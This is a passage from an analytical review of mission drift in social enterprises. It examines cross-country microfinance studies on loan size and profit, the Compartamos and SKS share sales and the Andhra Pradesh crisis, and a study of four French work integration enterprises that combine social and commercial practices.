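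The more influential part of the study asks which lenders make larger loans. Its starting point is a bank's profit equation. Leaving out deposits and risk, a lender earns a margin *m* on each dollar lent, and from this it must cover its cost per client, *c*, and its profit per client, *p*. The average loan, *L*, must then be

*L* = (*c* + *p*) / *m*.

Greater efficiency can let a lender become more profitable without leaving its poorer clients. For example, a lender with a margin of 20% and a cost of $30 per client breaks even on loans of $150. To make a profit of $10 per client, it can either raise its loan size to $200 or keep making loans of $150 and cut its cost per client to $20.

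Mersland and Strøm's estimates fit this reasoning. Where cost per client was one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) higher, the average loan was 0.85 standard deviations larger. For profit per client, the figure was 0.54. The link with cost held in all three of their main statistical models, and the link with profit in two. Higher costs also went with more lending to individuals and in cities, and with less focus on women. Mersland and Strøm conclude that critics of microfinance should worry less about commercialization and more about inefficiency. They cite Hishigsuren's case study of a lender in Bangladesh that increased its lending to the poor even after halving the time its loan officers spent with each group.

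The Bangladeshi case shows that this hopeful argument can hold, but the statistical support is weaker than it looks because the relationship in the equation is largely arithmetic. At a given margin, a larger loan brings in more money, so profit per client will usually be higher where loans are larger, whatever the managers intended. Large loans may also need more careful assessment, which raises the cost per client. In both cases, loan size would be driving profit and cost per client, rather than the reverse.

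Mersland and Strøm tried to solve this problem with instruments, which are variables that should affect loan size only through cost, profit or risk. They used national economic conditions, which they found to be weak instruments, and the lenders' own figures from the previous year. Their tests did not reject the instruments, but that is limited reassurance, because a lender may already have moved to richer clients the previous year, which would have changed that year's costs and profits.

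One further result complicates the conclusion that there was no drift. Loans grew as lenders aged in the model that compared year-to-year changes, once it allowed for cost and profit, but not in the other two models.

### For-profit and non-profit lenders

The newest cross-country study, *Impact of the Increasing Adoption of a Commercial Approach on Microfinance Institutions* (Sherpa, Olarewaju and Egbe, 2026), uses a much larger sample, covering 2,102 lenders in 114 countries from 2002 to 2016. The average loan was equal to a year's national income per head at for-profit lenders and 64% of that amount at non-profits. For-profit lenders also had more borrowers, averaging about 82,000 compared with 52,000 at non-profits.

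Sherpa and colleagues call this combination "a clear sign of mission drift". The difference is clear, but a for-profit lender that has always served shopkeepers has not moved away from poor clients. To show drift, a study would have to compare lenders before and after they became commercial, or at least show that the gap widened.

Their regression, which controls for lenders' assets and maturity and for conditions in each country, only weakly supports the gap in loan size. It estimates that for-profit status adds 1.38 years' income per head to the average loan, almost four times the 0.36 difference in simple averages, but the margin of error includes zero. A second regression implies that for-profit lenders have about four times as many borrowers as non-profits with the same assets. Loans are part of a lender's assets, so for-profit lenders could hardly have both four times as many borrowers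 and much larger loans. The simple averages are probably a better guide to the size of the gap.

Sherpa and colleagues found that commercial lenders had more borrowers, but that for-profit status had no significant effect on return on assets or on lenders' ability to cover their costs. These financial results don't support the argument, often made by defenders of commercial microfinance, that profit makes a lender sustainable and so allows it to reach more of the poor.

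Serrano-Cinca and colleagues also used loan size to measure drift. They studied 534 lenders in 80 countries, with six years of data for each from between 1999 and 2017, and asked who besides the borrowers gains or loses from drift. Lenders with larger loans spent a smaller share of their assets on staff, taxes and interest to banks, but a larger share on interest to savers. Small loans take a lot of labour, and many of the lenders that make them have no licence to accept savings.

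The paper describes these as effects of mission drift, but that goes further than its evidence. In comparisons of each lender with itself over time, the link between loan size and spending on staff was no longer significant. The study mostly describes how lenders with large loans differ from lenders with small ones, and it does not establish what happens to staff when a lender's loan size changes.

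### Why the results disagree

Reichert gathered 274 results from 61 studies of whether better financial performance goes with worse social performance. About 35% of the results contained at least one such trade-off. The share was 30% for studies that used MIX Market (a public database to which lenders report voluntarily), 34% for those that used data from rating agencies, and 64% for those that used data researchers had collected in other ways.

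This kind of count records whether a result was statistically significant but not how large it was, so a small study may miss a serious trade-off and a large study may detect a trivial one. A trade-off also differs from drift, because a lender can face one for decades and keep choosing to serve the poor. Still, the gap between 30% and 64% suggests that the choice of data affects the answer.

Voluntary reporting is one likely reason. In *Selective knowledge*, Bauchet and Morduch (2009) studied 2,072 lenders that reported between 2004 and 2006 to MIX Market or to the Microcredit Summit Campaign, a database with a more social focus. Lenders chose which database to use and which questions to answer. Bauchet and Morduch found that South Asian lenders and those more attentive to the poor were most likely to report on poverty. *The data question*, by the research group Financial Access Initiative,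 describes the lenders in MIX Market as mostly the "crème de la crème" in financial terms. It adds that Bauchet and Morduch got opposite results from the two databases about the trade-off between financial and social goals. Rating agencies check the figures more carefully, but lenders usually seek ratings to get outside funding, so rated lenders are a selected group too.

Studies also measure profit differently, which may explain why Cull and colleagues seem to contradict Mersland and Strøm. Mersland and Strøm found that higher profit per client went with larger loans, while Cull and colleagues found that, for lenders to individuals, a higher ratio of revenue to costs went with smaller loans. Both findings can be true of the same lenders. For example, one lender might earn $30 on each $100 loan and spend $25 to make it, while another earns $200 on each $1,000 loan and spends $180. The second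 makes more profit per client ($20 against $5), but the first has a higher ratio of revenue to costs (1.20 against 1.11).

The measures of outreach do not match well either. If small loans and a high share of women both indicate poor clients, the two should be closely related. But the correlation between average loan size and the share of women was −0.36 in the data of Cull and colleagues and −0.35 in those of Serrano-Cinca and colleagues. Each measure therefore accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in the other, so a lender could easily drift by one measure but not the other.

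Inflation and economic growth also make loan sizes hard to compare over time. If prices double and a vegetable seller's loan goes from $100 to $200, she can buy no more stock with it than before. Many studies therefore divide the average loan by national income per head, but Reichert points out that in unequal countries this income is well above what poor people earn. Suppose income per head rises from $1,000 to $2,000 while poor traders still earn $500. If a lender replaces its $100 loans to them with $180 loans to richer people, its ratio falls from 10% to 9%, which hides the drift. Incomes nearly doubled during the period Mersland and Strøm studied, but this is less reassuring than it seems because nobody knows how much of the growth reached the people microfinance was meant to serve.

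*Trade-off between outreach and sustainability of microfinance institutions* covers 71 lenders in ten sub-Saharan African countries and finds mixed evidence of a trade-off between reaching poorer clients and covering costs.

### Which claims hold up

The firmest finding in the literature is that small loans cost more to make per dollar lent. The studies in Reichert's 2016 collection found a trade-off between depth of outreach and a lender's expenses in nearly 93% of the cases where they compared the two. Every microfinance lender therefore has a lasting financial reason to prefer richer clients, though this doesn't show how many lenders act on it.

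There is little evidence that the industry as a whole moved away from the poor before 2008, although the flat average could have hidden many kinds of drift. The evidence on later years is inconsistent. In Reichert's 2016 count, trade-offs appeared in 31% of results from before 2008 and 41% of later ones, possibly because the financial crisis forced harder choices. But Reichert extended the count to 623 results for the version published in 2018, and concluded that trade-offs become less acute as the industry matures.

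Some lenders may more plausibly have drifted when they changed their legal form or funding, but here too the studies conflict. Sherpa and colleagues cite 2017 work by D'Espallier and others, who found that non-profits that had become commercial institutions made larger loans than those that had not. Mersland and Strøm cite a 2004 study by Fernando of 39 lenders that had made the same change, which concluded that their finances improved significantly and that they kept to their mission.

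Debt may also move lenders away from poor clients. *Commercialization and changes in capital structure in microfinance institutions*, using data from 2003 to 2008, found that very poor people made up a smaller share of clients at lenders that relied more on borrowed money, as the resource dependence account predicts. But creditors may prefer to lend to institutions that already have richer clients, in which case the debt would be a result of the change in clients rather than its cause.

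Researchers have not proven that pursuing profit generally drives out poor clients. Most of the evidence consists of correlations between profit and loan size, which would also appear if lenders had simply kept good clients whose businesses grew.

Average loan size also doesn't show how many poor clients a lender serves, which may matter more to poor people than the lender's average. Cull and colleagues left open whether large lenders, despite their larger loans, serve more very poor people in total. This is also unclear from Sherpa and colleagues' figures, in which the average for-profit lender has 82,000 borrowers. If 64% of them were as poor as the clients of the average non-profit, the for-profit lender would serve as many of these poorer clients as the non-profit does, plus nearly 30,000 richer people. To check this, researchers would need lenders' records of individual clients, including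 those who stopped borrowing.

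## Compartamos and SKS: microfinance lenders that sold shares to the public

People who believe that commercial microfinance betrayed the poor usually cite Compartamos in Mexico and SKS in India. Both began as non-profits, became companies and then sold shares on a stock exchange, Compartamos in 2007 and SKS in 2010. Critics objected mainly to how the lenders treated their poor clients, which average loan size does not measure, rather than to a shift toward richer ones.

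### From charity to bank in Mexico

Compartamos started in 1990 as a non-profit that lent small sums to poor women, mostly in the countryside. CGAP (2007), the microfinance policy body housed at the World Bank, published the fullest contemporary analysis of what followed. CGAP was not neutral, because it had given Compartamos $2 million in 1996.

By 2000 the non-profit had about 60,000 borrowers. To raise commercial funds, it moved its lending into a regulated for-profit company, in which it kept a large stake. The number of borrowers had grown by an average of 24% a year since 1996. After the move, it grew by 46% a year and reached 616,000 in 2006. The company received a full banking licence that June, and in April 2007 its owners sold about 30% of its shares to the public.

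Those owners had paid roughly $6 million for all their shares between 1998 and 2000. The sale valued the bank at more than $1.5 billion, which gave them a return of about 100% a year for eight years. The buyers paid about $450 million, none of which went to the bank, because the owners sold only existing shares.

| Seller | Stake before the sale | Money received |
|---|---|---|
| Compartamos non-profit | 39.2% | Over $100 million |
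| ACCION, an American non-profit that supports microfinance lenders | 18.1% | About $135 million |
| International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private investment arm | 10.6% | $40 million |
| Directors, managers and other private investors | 32.2% | Over $150 million |

The Compartamos non-profit planned to spend its proceeds on health and nutrition for poor Mexicans. ACCION used its proceeds to start a consumer protection campaign and new lenders in places such as Inner Mongolia and Ghana, according to MFTransparency's *What do IPOs bring to microfinance*. The private investors kept their proceeds and still held shares worth about another $300 million.

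CGAP concluded that aid money had not improperly enriched these investors. Nearly all the grants had gone to non-profits, which used some of the money to buy shares and then kept the gains. CGAP was more concerned that much of the company's value came from the interest its borrowers paid.

### Where the interest went

In 2005 Compartamos earned interest equal to about 86% of its average loan balance, compared with 31% for the median microfinance lender worldwide. Value-added tax brought the cost to Compartamos's borrowers above 100%.

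For every $100 it had lent, Compartamos took in about $88 that year. Running costs took $36 of this, borrowing costs $14, bad loans $3 and taxes $11, leaving a profit of $24. Compartamos would therefore have had to charge more than 50% just to break even. Its costs were high because the loans were very small relative to Mexican incomes, not because it was inefficient. Each employee served 197 borrowers, compared with a median of 127 elsewhere.

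Still, CGAP calculated that Compartamos could have charged 68% interest instead of 86% if it had accepted a 15% return on its shareholders' capital, which was normal for Mexican banks. Its actual return was over 50%. At the lower rate, a woman who owed $400 throughout the year would have saved $72.

The high interest rate predated the company. When inflation soared in 1995, the non-profit raised its rate above 100% to cover its costs. After inflation fell, its leaders could have lowered the rate, but they kept it high to pay for expansion because they wanted to reach a million poor women as soon as possible. CGAP found this defensible at the time, since a non-profit's surplus could only go to poor Mexicans, either as loans or as other services. The policy hardly changed after 2000, but part of the surplus now belonged to private investors, who could collect it by selling their shares.

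### The dispute over profit from poor borrowers

Muhammad Yunus, who founded the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2006, was the best-known critic. "Microcredit was created to fight the money lender, not to become the money lender," he said in an interview reproduced in NextBillion's *Online Extra* (2007). Grameen charged about 20% interest and relied on savings deposits instead of investors' capital.

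Yunus also argued that poor people's willingness to pay high interest does not justify charging it, according to the World Bank's *Muhammad Yunus challenges Compartamos bank*. This is his strongest point, because a trader whose only other source of money is a moneylender will accept almost any rate below the moneylender's. Her acceptance shows that she prefers the loan to the alternatives, not that the price is fair. A lender that exists to relieve her poverty should also have some reason to charge less than the most she can pay.

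Yunus's comparison with Grameen is less convincing. The Star Tribune, an American newspaper, put Compartamos's cost at about $152 a year per client, on an average loan of $450. At Grameen's rate of 20%, that loan would bring in $90 a year. The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, points out that skilled staff cost more in Latin America than in South Asia. Even a Mexican lender with Yunus's motives could not have charged Grameen's rate without a subsidy.

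The company's founders, Carlos Danel and Carlos Labarthe, replied to their critics in 2008 with *A Letter to Our Peers*, in which they wrote that the main contribution of microfinance is to expand the market. On this view, profit pays for growth and attracts investors and imitators, who bring in far more money than donors would give. Competition should then lower prices. An article on MicroCapital, a microfinance news site, supported this argument. It reported that seven new regulated lenders had begun to compete with Compartamos since it started to pursue profit, and that Compartamos's rate had fallen from 115% over seven years.

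The defence is strongest for women who have no loan at all. A low-interest lender with 60,000 clients does nothing for the other 556,000 people Compartamos was serving by 2006. If access to credit matters a great deal to them, making them wait for years while a charity looks for donors also harms them, although no one's accounts record that harm.

CGAP agreed that rapid growth was worth pursuing but doubted that it required such high profits. After 2000, development agencies and socially motivated funds competed to invest in good microfinance lenders. Compartamos owed only $1.35 for each dollar of shareholders' capital, so it could probably have borrowed more. It could also have sold new shares to social investors, though this would have reduced the existing owners' stakes. Compartamos had reasons other than greed to refuse, such as wanting to show Mexican financiers that microfinance was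 real banking. Ashta and Hudon, in *To whom should we be fair?*, likewise argue that the company could have met its objectives without these ethical trade-offs.

Private investors held only a third of Compartamos's shares before the sale, which makes it harder to attribute the company's choices to them, as the resource dependence account would. The Compartamos non-profit, ACCION and the International Finance Corporation, all committed to development, held the rest. CGAP found it especially troubling that these three had not insisted on better terms for borrowers. Owners with a social purpose do not protect clients if they also believe that high profits serve that purpose.

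In *Long-Run Price Elasticities of Demand for Credit*, Karlan and Zinman (2019) randomly varied Compartamos's interest rates across 80 regions for 29 months. For each 1% cut in the rate, borrowing rose by about 1.1% in the first year and 2.9% by the third. Profits also increased from the second year, although this estimate is imprecise. If cheaper loans can raise profits, the interests of shareholders and clients conflict less than Yunus supposed, and high rates are less necessary than the founders supposed. Competitors did not cut their own rates in response, which suggests that competition lowers prices slowly.

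### What the loans did for borrowers

Reaching more people is worth a high price only if the loans help them. Angelucci, Karlan and Zinman (2015), in *Microcredit Impacts*, tested whether they did when Compartamos expanded into part of Sonora, a Mexican state bordering Arizona. They divided the area into 238 neighbourhoods and towns and randomly chose about half for the new loans, which cost about 110% a year. An average of 27 months after lending began, surveyors who did not know about the experiment interviewed 16,560 women who ran a business, hoped to start one or would consider a loan.

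In the chosen places, 18.9% of these women had borrowed from Compartamos, compared with 5.8% elsewhere, where some women got around the address checks. The table shows average differences between all the women in the two groups, whether or not they borrowed.

| Outcome | Without the expansion | Difference with the expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Household had any loan in the past two years | 53.7% | +5.1 percentage points |
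| Business revenue over two weeks | 450 pesos | +121 pesos |
| Business expenses over two weeks | 327 pesos | +119 pesos |
| Business profit over two weeks | 145 pesos | 0 pesos |
| Household sold an asset to help repay a loan | 4.9% | −1.0 percentage point |
| Depression | Average score set at zero | 0.046 standard deviations better |

Some businesses grew, but their costs grew about as much as their sales. Angelucci and colleagues found no clear change in household income or in most kinds of spending. Women gained slightly more say in household decisions and trusted other people slightly more. Of the 37 outcomes, 12 changed by a statistically significant amount.

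These averages understate the effect on borrowers, because the expansion led only about 13 in every 100 women to borrow from Compartamos. If the loans affected nobody else, the effect on each of those borrowers would be about eight times the figures in the table. Depression would then have fallen by more than a third of a standard deviation, a noticeable change but not a transformation. The profit estimate is also rough, with a margin of error of about 76 pesos in either direction, or half the usual profit, even before multiplying by eight.

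The trial gives little support to the fear that loans at 100% interest push most borrowers into ruin. Fewer households had to sell belongings to repay a debt, and household spending on cigarettes, sweets and soda fell slightly. These are averages, though, and some people may still have been harmed. Informal borrowing rose by 1.1 percentage points, perhaps because some women needed money to repay Compartamos, and food spending fell among the households that spent least on food.

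The trial also measured the effect of adding one more lender to a market where over half of households already borrowed, often at similar rates, and did not compare expensive loans with cheap ones. Its results still weaken the founders' main argument, which multiplies the number of clients by the benefit to each. If the typical benefit is modest, reaching half a million extra clients is a weaker justification, and $72 a year in avoidable interest matters more.

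### Did Compartamos drift?

Compartamos's founders delivered the credit they had promised to large numbers of poor women. The average loan grew from $127 in 1999 to $440 in 2006. CGAP attributed much of this growth to a change in the company's rules, which had limited first loans to very small amounts. When Compartamos offered larger loans, almost every client took the largest available. CGAP was reluctant to call this mission drift without evidence that branches had moved to richer neighbourhoods.

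There is a stronger case that Compartamos drifted in how it divided the gains. It had always presented itself as balancing profit against its clients' welfare, but its decisions after 2000 are hard to distinguish from those of a company that simply maximized profit. That would date the drift to the change of legal form, seven years before the share sale. The main evidence against drift is that interest rates fell during this period. NextBillion quotes Danel as saying they had fallen by 30% in six years as the bank became more efficient.

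Nobody had defined the right balance in advance, so the company could describe any level of profit as a balance. CGAP admitted that its grant set no conditions on future interest rates or profits, because it had expected the leaders' motives or future competition to keep both reasonable. Danel and Labarthe conceded in their letter that people in microfinance disagreed about how much profit was appropriate, according to NextBillion's *Mexican microfinance institution Compartamos breaks silence on IPO* (2008).

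The 2007 sale made Compartamos less likely to return to lower profits. The new shareholders had paid 27 times its annual earnings, so they needed profits to grow. The three development-minded owners now held slightly less than half the shares, although they could still control the company if they voted together.

Compartamos kept growing. Its *Annual and Sustainability Report 2015* records 3.2 million clients in three countries. In 2026 the bank is still the core of a larger group, Gentera. Some 31 years after the founding, Gentera said it served more than four million people in Mexico and Peru.

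### SKS and the price of growth

SKS launched in 1998 and lent to groups of poor women in India. When it became a company, its first shareholders were trusts set up to benefit its borrowers. *Indian Microfinance Goes Public*, by Chen, Rasmussen and colleagues, examines this arrangement. Venture capitalists and other private investors later joined the trusts as shareholders. When SKS sold shares to the public on 28 July 2010, it had 5.8 million clients, more than any other microfinance lender in India.

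SKS's share sale raised $342 million, according to FinanceAsia's *Investing in the poor in India*. Of this, $155 million was new capital for SKS, and the rest went to existing shareholders who sold their shares. The defence that selling shares pays for more lending therefore fits SKS better than Compartamos, which received nothing from its sale.

SKS had grown by an average of 165% a year since 2004, according to CGAP's *6 Questions for SKS*. A lender with 100 loan officers that expanded its staff at that rate would have about 700 two years later, and at least 600 of them would have less than two years' experience. Supervising how so many new people treat borrowers would be difficult even for managers with no other goal.

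Investors expected the growth to continue and paid 40 times SKS's annual earnings. That was a much higher multiple than for Compartamos, whose return on shareholders' capital had been more than twice as high. CGAP's *SKS IPO Success and Excess* judged that the company's prospects alone did not justify the price. A high share price puts managers under pressure to keep growing, though it does not require them to lend recklessly. Indian law also barred SKS from taking public deposits, so it depended on banks and investors for the money it lent.

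### The Andhra Pradesh crisis

In October 2010, eleven weeks after the sale, the government of Andhra Pradesh issued an emergency ordinance against abusive microlending, and the state legislature made it law in December. SKS had started in this southern state and still had many borrowers there. The ordinance followed reports of women borrowing from several lenders at once, loan officers harassing them, and suicides. It required lenders to register with local officials, restricted where and how often they could collect payments, and made it harder to give a borrower a second loan. Repayments across the state almost stopped.

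This collapse could have happened even if most borrowers were able to pay. Once the state had made future loans unlikely, even a prosperous borrower had little reason to repay, especially if her neighbours had stopped. Banks elsewhere in India then became reluctant to fund microfinance companies, which had no deposits to use instead.

The share sale, the rapid growth, the ordinance and the later losses are well documented, but the role of SKS in borrowers' deaths is not settled. State officials and newspapers attributed many suicides in 2010 to pressure from microfinance lenders. In 2012 the Associated Press reported that an investigation commissioned by SKS had linked its employees to at least seven of them, while SKS publicly denied responsibility. The investigation deserves more weight than a newspaper's count of deaths among borrowers, because any population of several million people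 will include suicides unrelated to loans, but it is not a court's finding.

The state government also had interests of its own, since it supported a large programme of savings and credit groups for poor women that competed with private lenders for the same borrowers. This may help explain why the state's response was severe enough to halt the private lenders' business, though it doesn't make the complaints false.

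Breza and Kinnan (2021), in *Measuring the Equilibrium Impacts of Credit*, studied the effects of the loss of credit in districts outside Andhra Pradesh. The ordinance did not apply there, but some lenders had to cut back because of their losses inside the state. Districts that relied on these lenders lost more credit than districts whose lenders had little business in Andhra Pradesh. In the harder-hit districts, daily wages for casual workers fell, as did household wage earnings and consumption. The likely reason is that borrowers spent less in local shops and hired fewer people, which also hurt people who had never borrowed.

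These results may be compatible with the small effects in Sonora. A sudden loss of credit across a whole district can do more harm than the gradual arrival of one more lender does good, because families and businesses have already made plans that depend on the next loan. Breza and Kinnan's findings suggest that microfinance was useful to the Indian economy, but they do not show that SKS treated its clients well, since a lender can support local wages and still bully people who fall behind on their payments.

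### Did SKS drift?

SKS promised to serve poor women, and in 2010 most of its clients were still poor women in rural areas. If it drifted from its mission, it was by putting growth ahead of care in lending and collection. The speed of its growth and the reports of harassment make this plausible, but they do not show how common the abuse was or whether SKS behaved worse than its rivals.

The stock market cannot have been the original cause. SKS's loans usually lasted about a year, so most of those outstanding in October 2010 were made before the share sale. The pressure could have come from the earlier private investors, or from managers who wanted to show the market impressive growth. It could also have come from competition, since Indian microfinance was growing very fast and lenders that never sold shares to the public had the same trouble collecting their loans.

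Yunus warned of the danger in promising investors large profits from the poor. A commentator at the Center for Global Development criticized his argument before the crisis but wrote afterwards that events in India had "to a degree" vindicated him. That seems fair if his warning is read as covering profit-seeking owners in general, not only share sales. SKS's first shareholders had been trusts for its own borrowers, but this did not keep the company cautious once other investors arrived.

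SKS wrote off most of its loans in Andhra Pradesh, and its founder, Vikram Akula, left in 2011. The company recovered by lending in other states and changed its name to Bharat Financial Inclusion in 2016. In 2019 it merged with IndusInd Bank, a commercial bank that now makes small loans through a subsidiary called Bharat Financial Inclusion.

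## Four French work integration enterprises: combining practices from two logics

The French state monitors the work integration social enterprises (WISEs) it subsidizes more closely than CGAP monitored Compartamos. A WISE hires long-term unemployed people for two years and sells what they produce. Its trainees might recycle computers, cook meals, tend gardens or do temporary work at other companies. They receive close supervision and individual counselling, and should then be ready to work for an ordinary employer.

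Social workers set up the first WISEs in the late 1970s, frustrated that the unqualified young people they worked with had such trouble getting jobs in ordinary companies. By 2007 France had about 1,100 WISEs, according to the working paper *Inside the hybrid organization* (Pache and Santos, 2010). The average WISE had an income of €1 million, about 80% of it from sales, and employed the equivalent of 24 full-time staff, 15 of them trainees. The state paid €9,681 per trainee to offset low productivity and the cost of extra supervision, except in temporary work, which had a different subsidy. At that rate, 15 trainees would bring in about €145,000, or less than 15% of the average income.

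Neither side fully accepted these enterprises. Some established social organizations called them exploiters, and ordinary companies complained about competing with subsidized rivals.

### What accreditation prevented

Everyone Pache and Santos interviewed agreed that a WISE exists to get long-term unemployed people back into work. Some had heard rumours of WISEs run for profit, but nobody could name one. This agreement is weak evidence by itself, since BancoSol's bankers and social workers could also all say they served the poor, but in France the state enforced the agreed purpose.

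A WISE needs accreditation from the local office of the labour ministry. Before deciding, the office consults a commission that includes local officials, the national employment agency, trade unions and the regional union of WISEs. The office can later withdraw the accreditation if the WISE neglects its social obligations. A WISE may hire as trainees only people whom the employment agency has identified as needing this kind of help.

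A French WISE that filled its vacancies with experienced bakers, as in the hypothetical example of Hot Bread Kitchen, could lose its right to operate, because the employment agency would not class those bakers as needing help. This complicates the resource dependence account. If an organization simply favored whoever supplied most of its money, WISEs would favor their customers. The state supplies much less money but, unlike any customer, it can shut a WISE down.

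The controls have gaps. One expert told Pache and Santos that the main risk was hiring people who did not need the help, and admitted that "everyone has done that occasionally". The expert thought the employment agency would stop anyone who did it systematically. But a WISE could also choose the most capable people among those the agency had approved. A site manager at one enterprise feared that staff would one day start turning away applicants they thought they could not help. Every trainee would still be eligible, and productivity would probably improve, so an inspector might see nothing wrong.

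Accreditation also depends on who advises on it. The regional unions of WISEs had a lot of influence in the commissions because they usually knew the applicants. In 2008 the social workers who had led the national federation since its founding lost a bitter election to younger professionals with a more commercial outlook. If opinion in the regional unions shifted the same way, the commissions might start to tolerate practices they had once refused.

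### Three ways to handle one dispute

The state decided whom a WISE could train but left it free to organize itself. How to organize became contentious when an enterprise expanded to several cities. Under the social welfare logic, each site should be independent and adapt to local needs, whereas under the commercial logic, all sites should work the same way so that customers know what they are buying. A manager at one recycling enterprise said its main industrial partner had no patience with sites that wanted to do things differently and would go to a competitor.

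Pache and Santos studied four enterprises, which they call Socycle, Temporg, Busitech and Work&Co. They handled standard procedures differently. Socycle wrote procedures for all its sites, but the sites did not always follow them. This is decoupling, or officially adopting a practice while doing something else. Temporg chose a compromise, which alters a practice so that it partly satisfies each logic. It standardized personnel management, accounting, computing and training but let each site set its own prices and run its own sales.

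Busitech and Work&Co followed the social welfare logic in having no common procedures across their sites. Selective coupling, or combining whole practices from each logic, is visible only when one looks at several practices together. Work&Co's sites, for example, had complete freedom over procedures, but all of them were for-profit companies, the legal form that the commercial logic favours.

### Forty practices in four enterprises

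Earlier research had mostly examined one practice at a time, which makes selective coupling easy to miss. Pache and Santos therefore compared ten practices in each enterprise. They chose two recycling businesses and two temporary work agencies. In each pair, one enterprise originated in the social sector and the other in a multinational company.

| | Socycle | Temporg | Busitech | Work&Co |
|---|---|---|---|---|
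| Business | Recycling appliances | Temporary work | Recycling computers | Temporary work |
| Origin | Social sector | Social sector | Multinational | Multinational |
| Founded | 1985 | 1991 | 1995 | 1994 |
| Sites in 2007 | 48 | 23 | 5 | 5 |
| Trainees (full-time equivalent) | 800 | 700 | 30 | 170 |
| Total income | €28 million | €21 million | €1.6 million | €5 million |
| Share from sales | 70% | 85% | 80% | 85% |

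In 2007 and 2008 the researchers carried out 62 interviews, 48 about the individual enterprises and 14 with experts on the field. They also read annual reports and press articles, then classified each practice as social, commercial, decoupled or a compromise.

| Practice | Social version / commercial version | Socycle | Temporg | Busitech | Work&Co |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of sites | Independent / branches | Social | Commercial | Social | Social |
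| Legal status | Non-profit / for-profit | Compromise | Commercial | Commercial | Commercial |
| Owners | Guardians of the mission / investors | Social | Compromise | Social | Compromise |
| Profits | Reinvested / paid to owners | Social | Social | Compromise | Decoupled |
| Local people in site governance | Yes / no | Social | Social | Social | Compromise |
| Brand | Local / national | Commercial | Commercial | Decoupled | Social |
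| Procedures | Local / standard | Decoupled | Compromise | Social | Social |
| Monitoring of sites | Local / central | Commercial | Commercial | Social | Social |
| Professional body | WISE federation / industry federation | Both | Both | Compromise | Both |
| Volunteers in daily operations | Yes / no | Commercial | Commercial | Social | Social |

Only ten of the 40 practices mixed the two logics. Three of these were decoupled and seven were compromises. The enterprises had taken the other 30 intact from one logic or the other.

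At three enterprises, every site belonged to both professional bodies. Pache and Santos counted this as one intact social practice and one intact commercial practice, so their total for each of these enterprises is 11. Joining both bodies could also be classified as a compromise, as they classified Socycle's combination of non-profit and for-profit sites. That would raise the number of compromises to 13 out of 40, still a minority.

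The combinations also lasted. About 80% of the practices in 2007 were similar to those the enterprises had adopted when they first expanded. Leaders at two enterprises wanted more commercial practices. At Socycle, a proposal to let private investors buy shares in the for-profit sites upset early activists, who thought the enterprise was abandoning its mission. Their reaction fits the idea of social imprinting, in which a founding team's early emphasis on the mission continues to influence the organization. At Work&Co, site managers resisted a common brand that would have tied them to the multinational.

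### Why whole practices may work better than mixtures

The term "selective coupling" comes from the published version of the study, *Inside the hybrid organization* (2013), which presents the practice as a way to gain legitimacy without burdensome deception or negotiation. Deception is difficult for a WISE because it deals with the same officials, social agencies and customers for years, and any of them may notice that a written procedure isn't followed.

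Compromises take work to maintain. Socycle had to meet the administrative requirements of both non-profits and companies. Temporg and Work&Co, whose shareholders included both non-profits and investors, had to spend time calming tensions between them. A compromise may also leave everyone dissatisfied, whereas an established practice taken whole from one logic fully satisfies at least one group and needs little explanation.

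Socycle's ownership arrangement shows how practices adopted intact from each logic can support one another. One site director set up a for-profit company because customers tended to see a non-profit as financially weak and unprofessional. A local non-profit owned each of Socycle's for-profit companies, so the profits went back into training. Socycle could therefore look like a business to customers without giving investors a claim on its profits.

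Temporg also reinvested its profits, but private investors owned 41% of it, and only a moral agreement among the shareholders kept it from paying dividends. The classification treats the two enterprises alike on this practice, although Temporg could abandon it much more easily. The borrowers' trusts at SKS had proved a similarly weak safeguard.

ESSEC, Pache's business school, summarized the published article in *Multiple Logics, One Goal?*, which describes an enterprise much like Socycle as having standardized its operations nationwide. According to the working paper, Socycle did not fully follow its standard procedures. The difference may only be due to simplification, but it shows how easily an observer can mistake a decoupled practice for a real one.

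### Distrust of commercial founders

The two enterprises with origins in multinationals adopted 12 social practices and three commercial ones, while the two from the social sector adopted eight social practices and ten commercial ones. Both pairs therefore adopted more practices from the other sector than from their own.

Pache and Santos attribute this to distrust. Two training managers at a multinational temporary work agency created Work&Co, and young retirees from a multinational computer company created Busitech. People in the social sector assumed both groups of founders were after money or good publicity. Officials told Work&Co's founders not to "even bother filing" an application for accreditation. The accreditation commission rejected Busitech's site in Bordeaux, and its founders needed help from the regional prefect, the state's senior local representative, to get a second application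 through.

Work&Co's leaders first considered setting up wholly owned subsidiaries, as their parent company normally did. After the regional union of WISEs reacted badly, they adopted what they called a "chameleon tactic", working with respected local social organizations and taking minority stakes in independent enterprises. Busitech also found a well-known social partner in Paris, whose president said the alliance had persuaded the commission. Socycle and Temporg already had the social sector's trust, so they could build national brands and central offices without raising suspicion.

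The 2013 article calls this the "Trojan horse" pattern, in which organizations from the commercial world adopt social practices to gain entry to a field that distrusts them. The interviews support this explanation well for Work&Co's choice of independent sites, because its leaders changed their plan after a specific objection. The evidence that it explains the other practices is weaker.

The whole difference between the two pairs comes from brand, procedures, monitoring and volunteers. On these four practices, the two enterprises with commercial founders, which came from multinationals, chose the social version seven times out of eight, while the two from the social sector never did. On form, legal status, ownership, profits and local governance, the enterprises from the social sector chose the social version more often, six times out of ten compared with four.

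Size could explain much of this. Socycle had 48 sites and Temporg had 23, while Busitech and Work&Co had five each. A network of five sites has less need of a central office to monitor them, and Busitech, with an income of €1.6 million, could hardly have afforded one. Volunteers also appeal to an organization with little money.

Distrust might still have been the underlying cause if it kept these enterprises small. Distrust also had delayed effects. Work&Co made its sites independent to win acceptance, and years later the site managers used that independence to resist a common brand. To separate the effects of size from those of distrust, researchers would need to study a large WISE with commercial founders or a small network with social ones.

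Paying profits to owners deserves more attention than any other practice in the comparison, because an enterprise could adopt nine social practices and still drift from its mission through this one. Neither enterprise from the social sector paid profits to its owners. Busitech occasionally did, and so did Work&Co, which had announced that it would not. These payments may have been small, but they are closer to what people fear from mission drift than a shared logo or an accounting manual.

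The three cases of decoupling also differ in what they concealed. Socycle's unused procedures and Busitech's brand, which was little more than a common name, made them look more commercial than they were, while Work&Co's promise about profits made it look more social than it was. Misangyi (2016), who studied 28 business facilities that had adopted environmental management systems, argues that the meaning of decoupling depends on the intentions it is connected to. By that reasoning, we can learn little about whether an organization is neglecting its mission from counting its decoupled practices.

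### Four successful survivors

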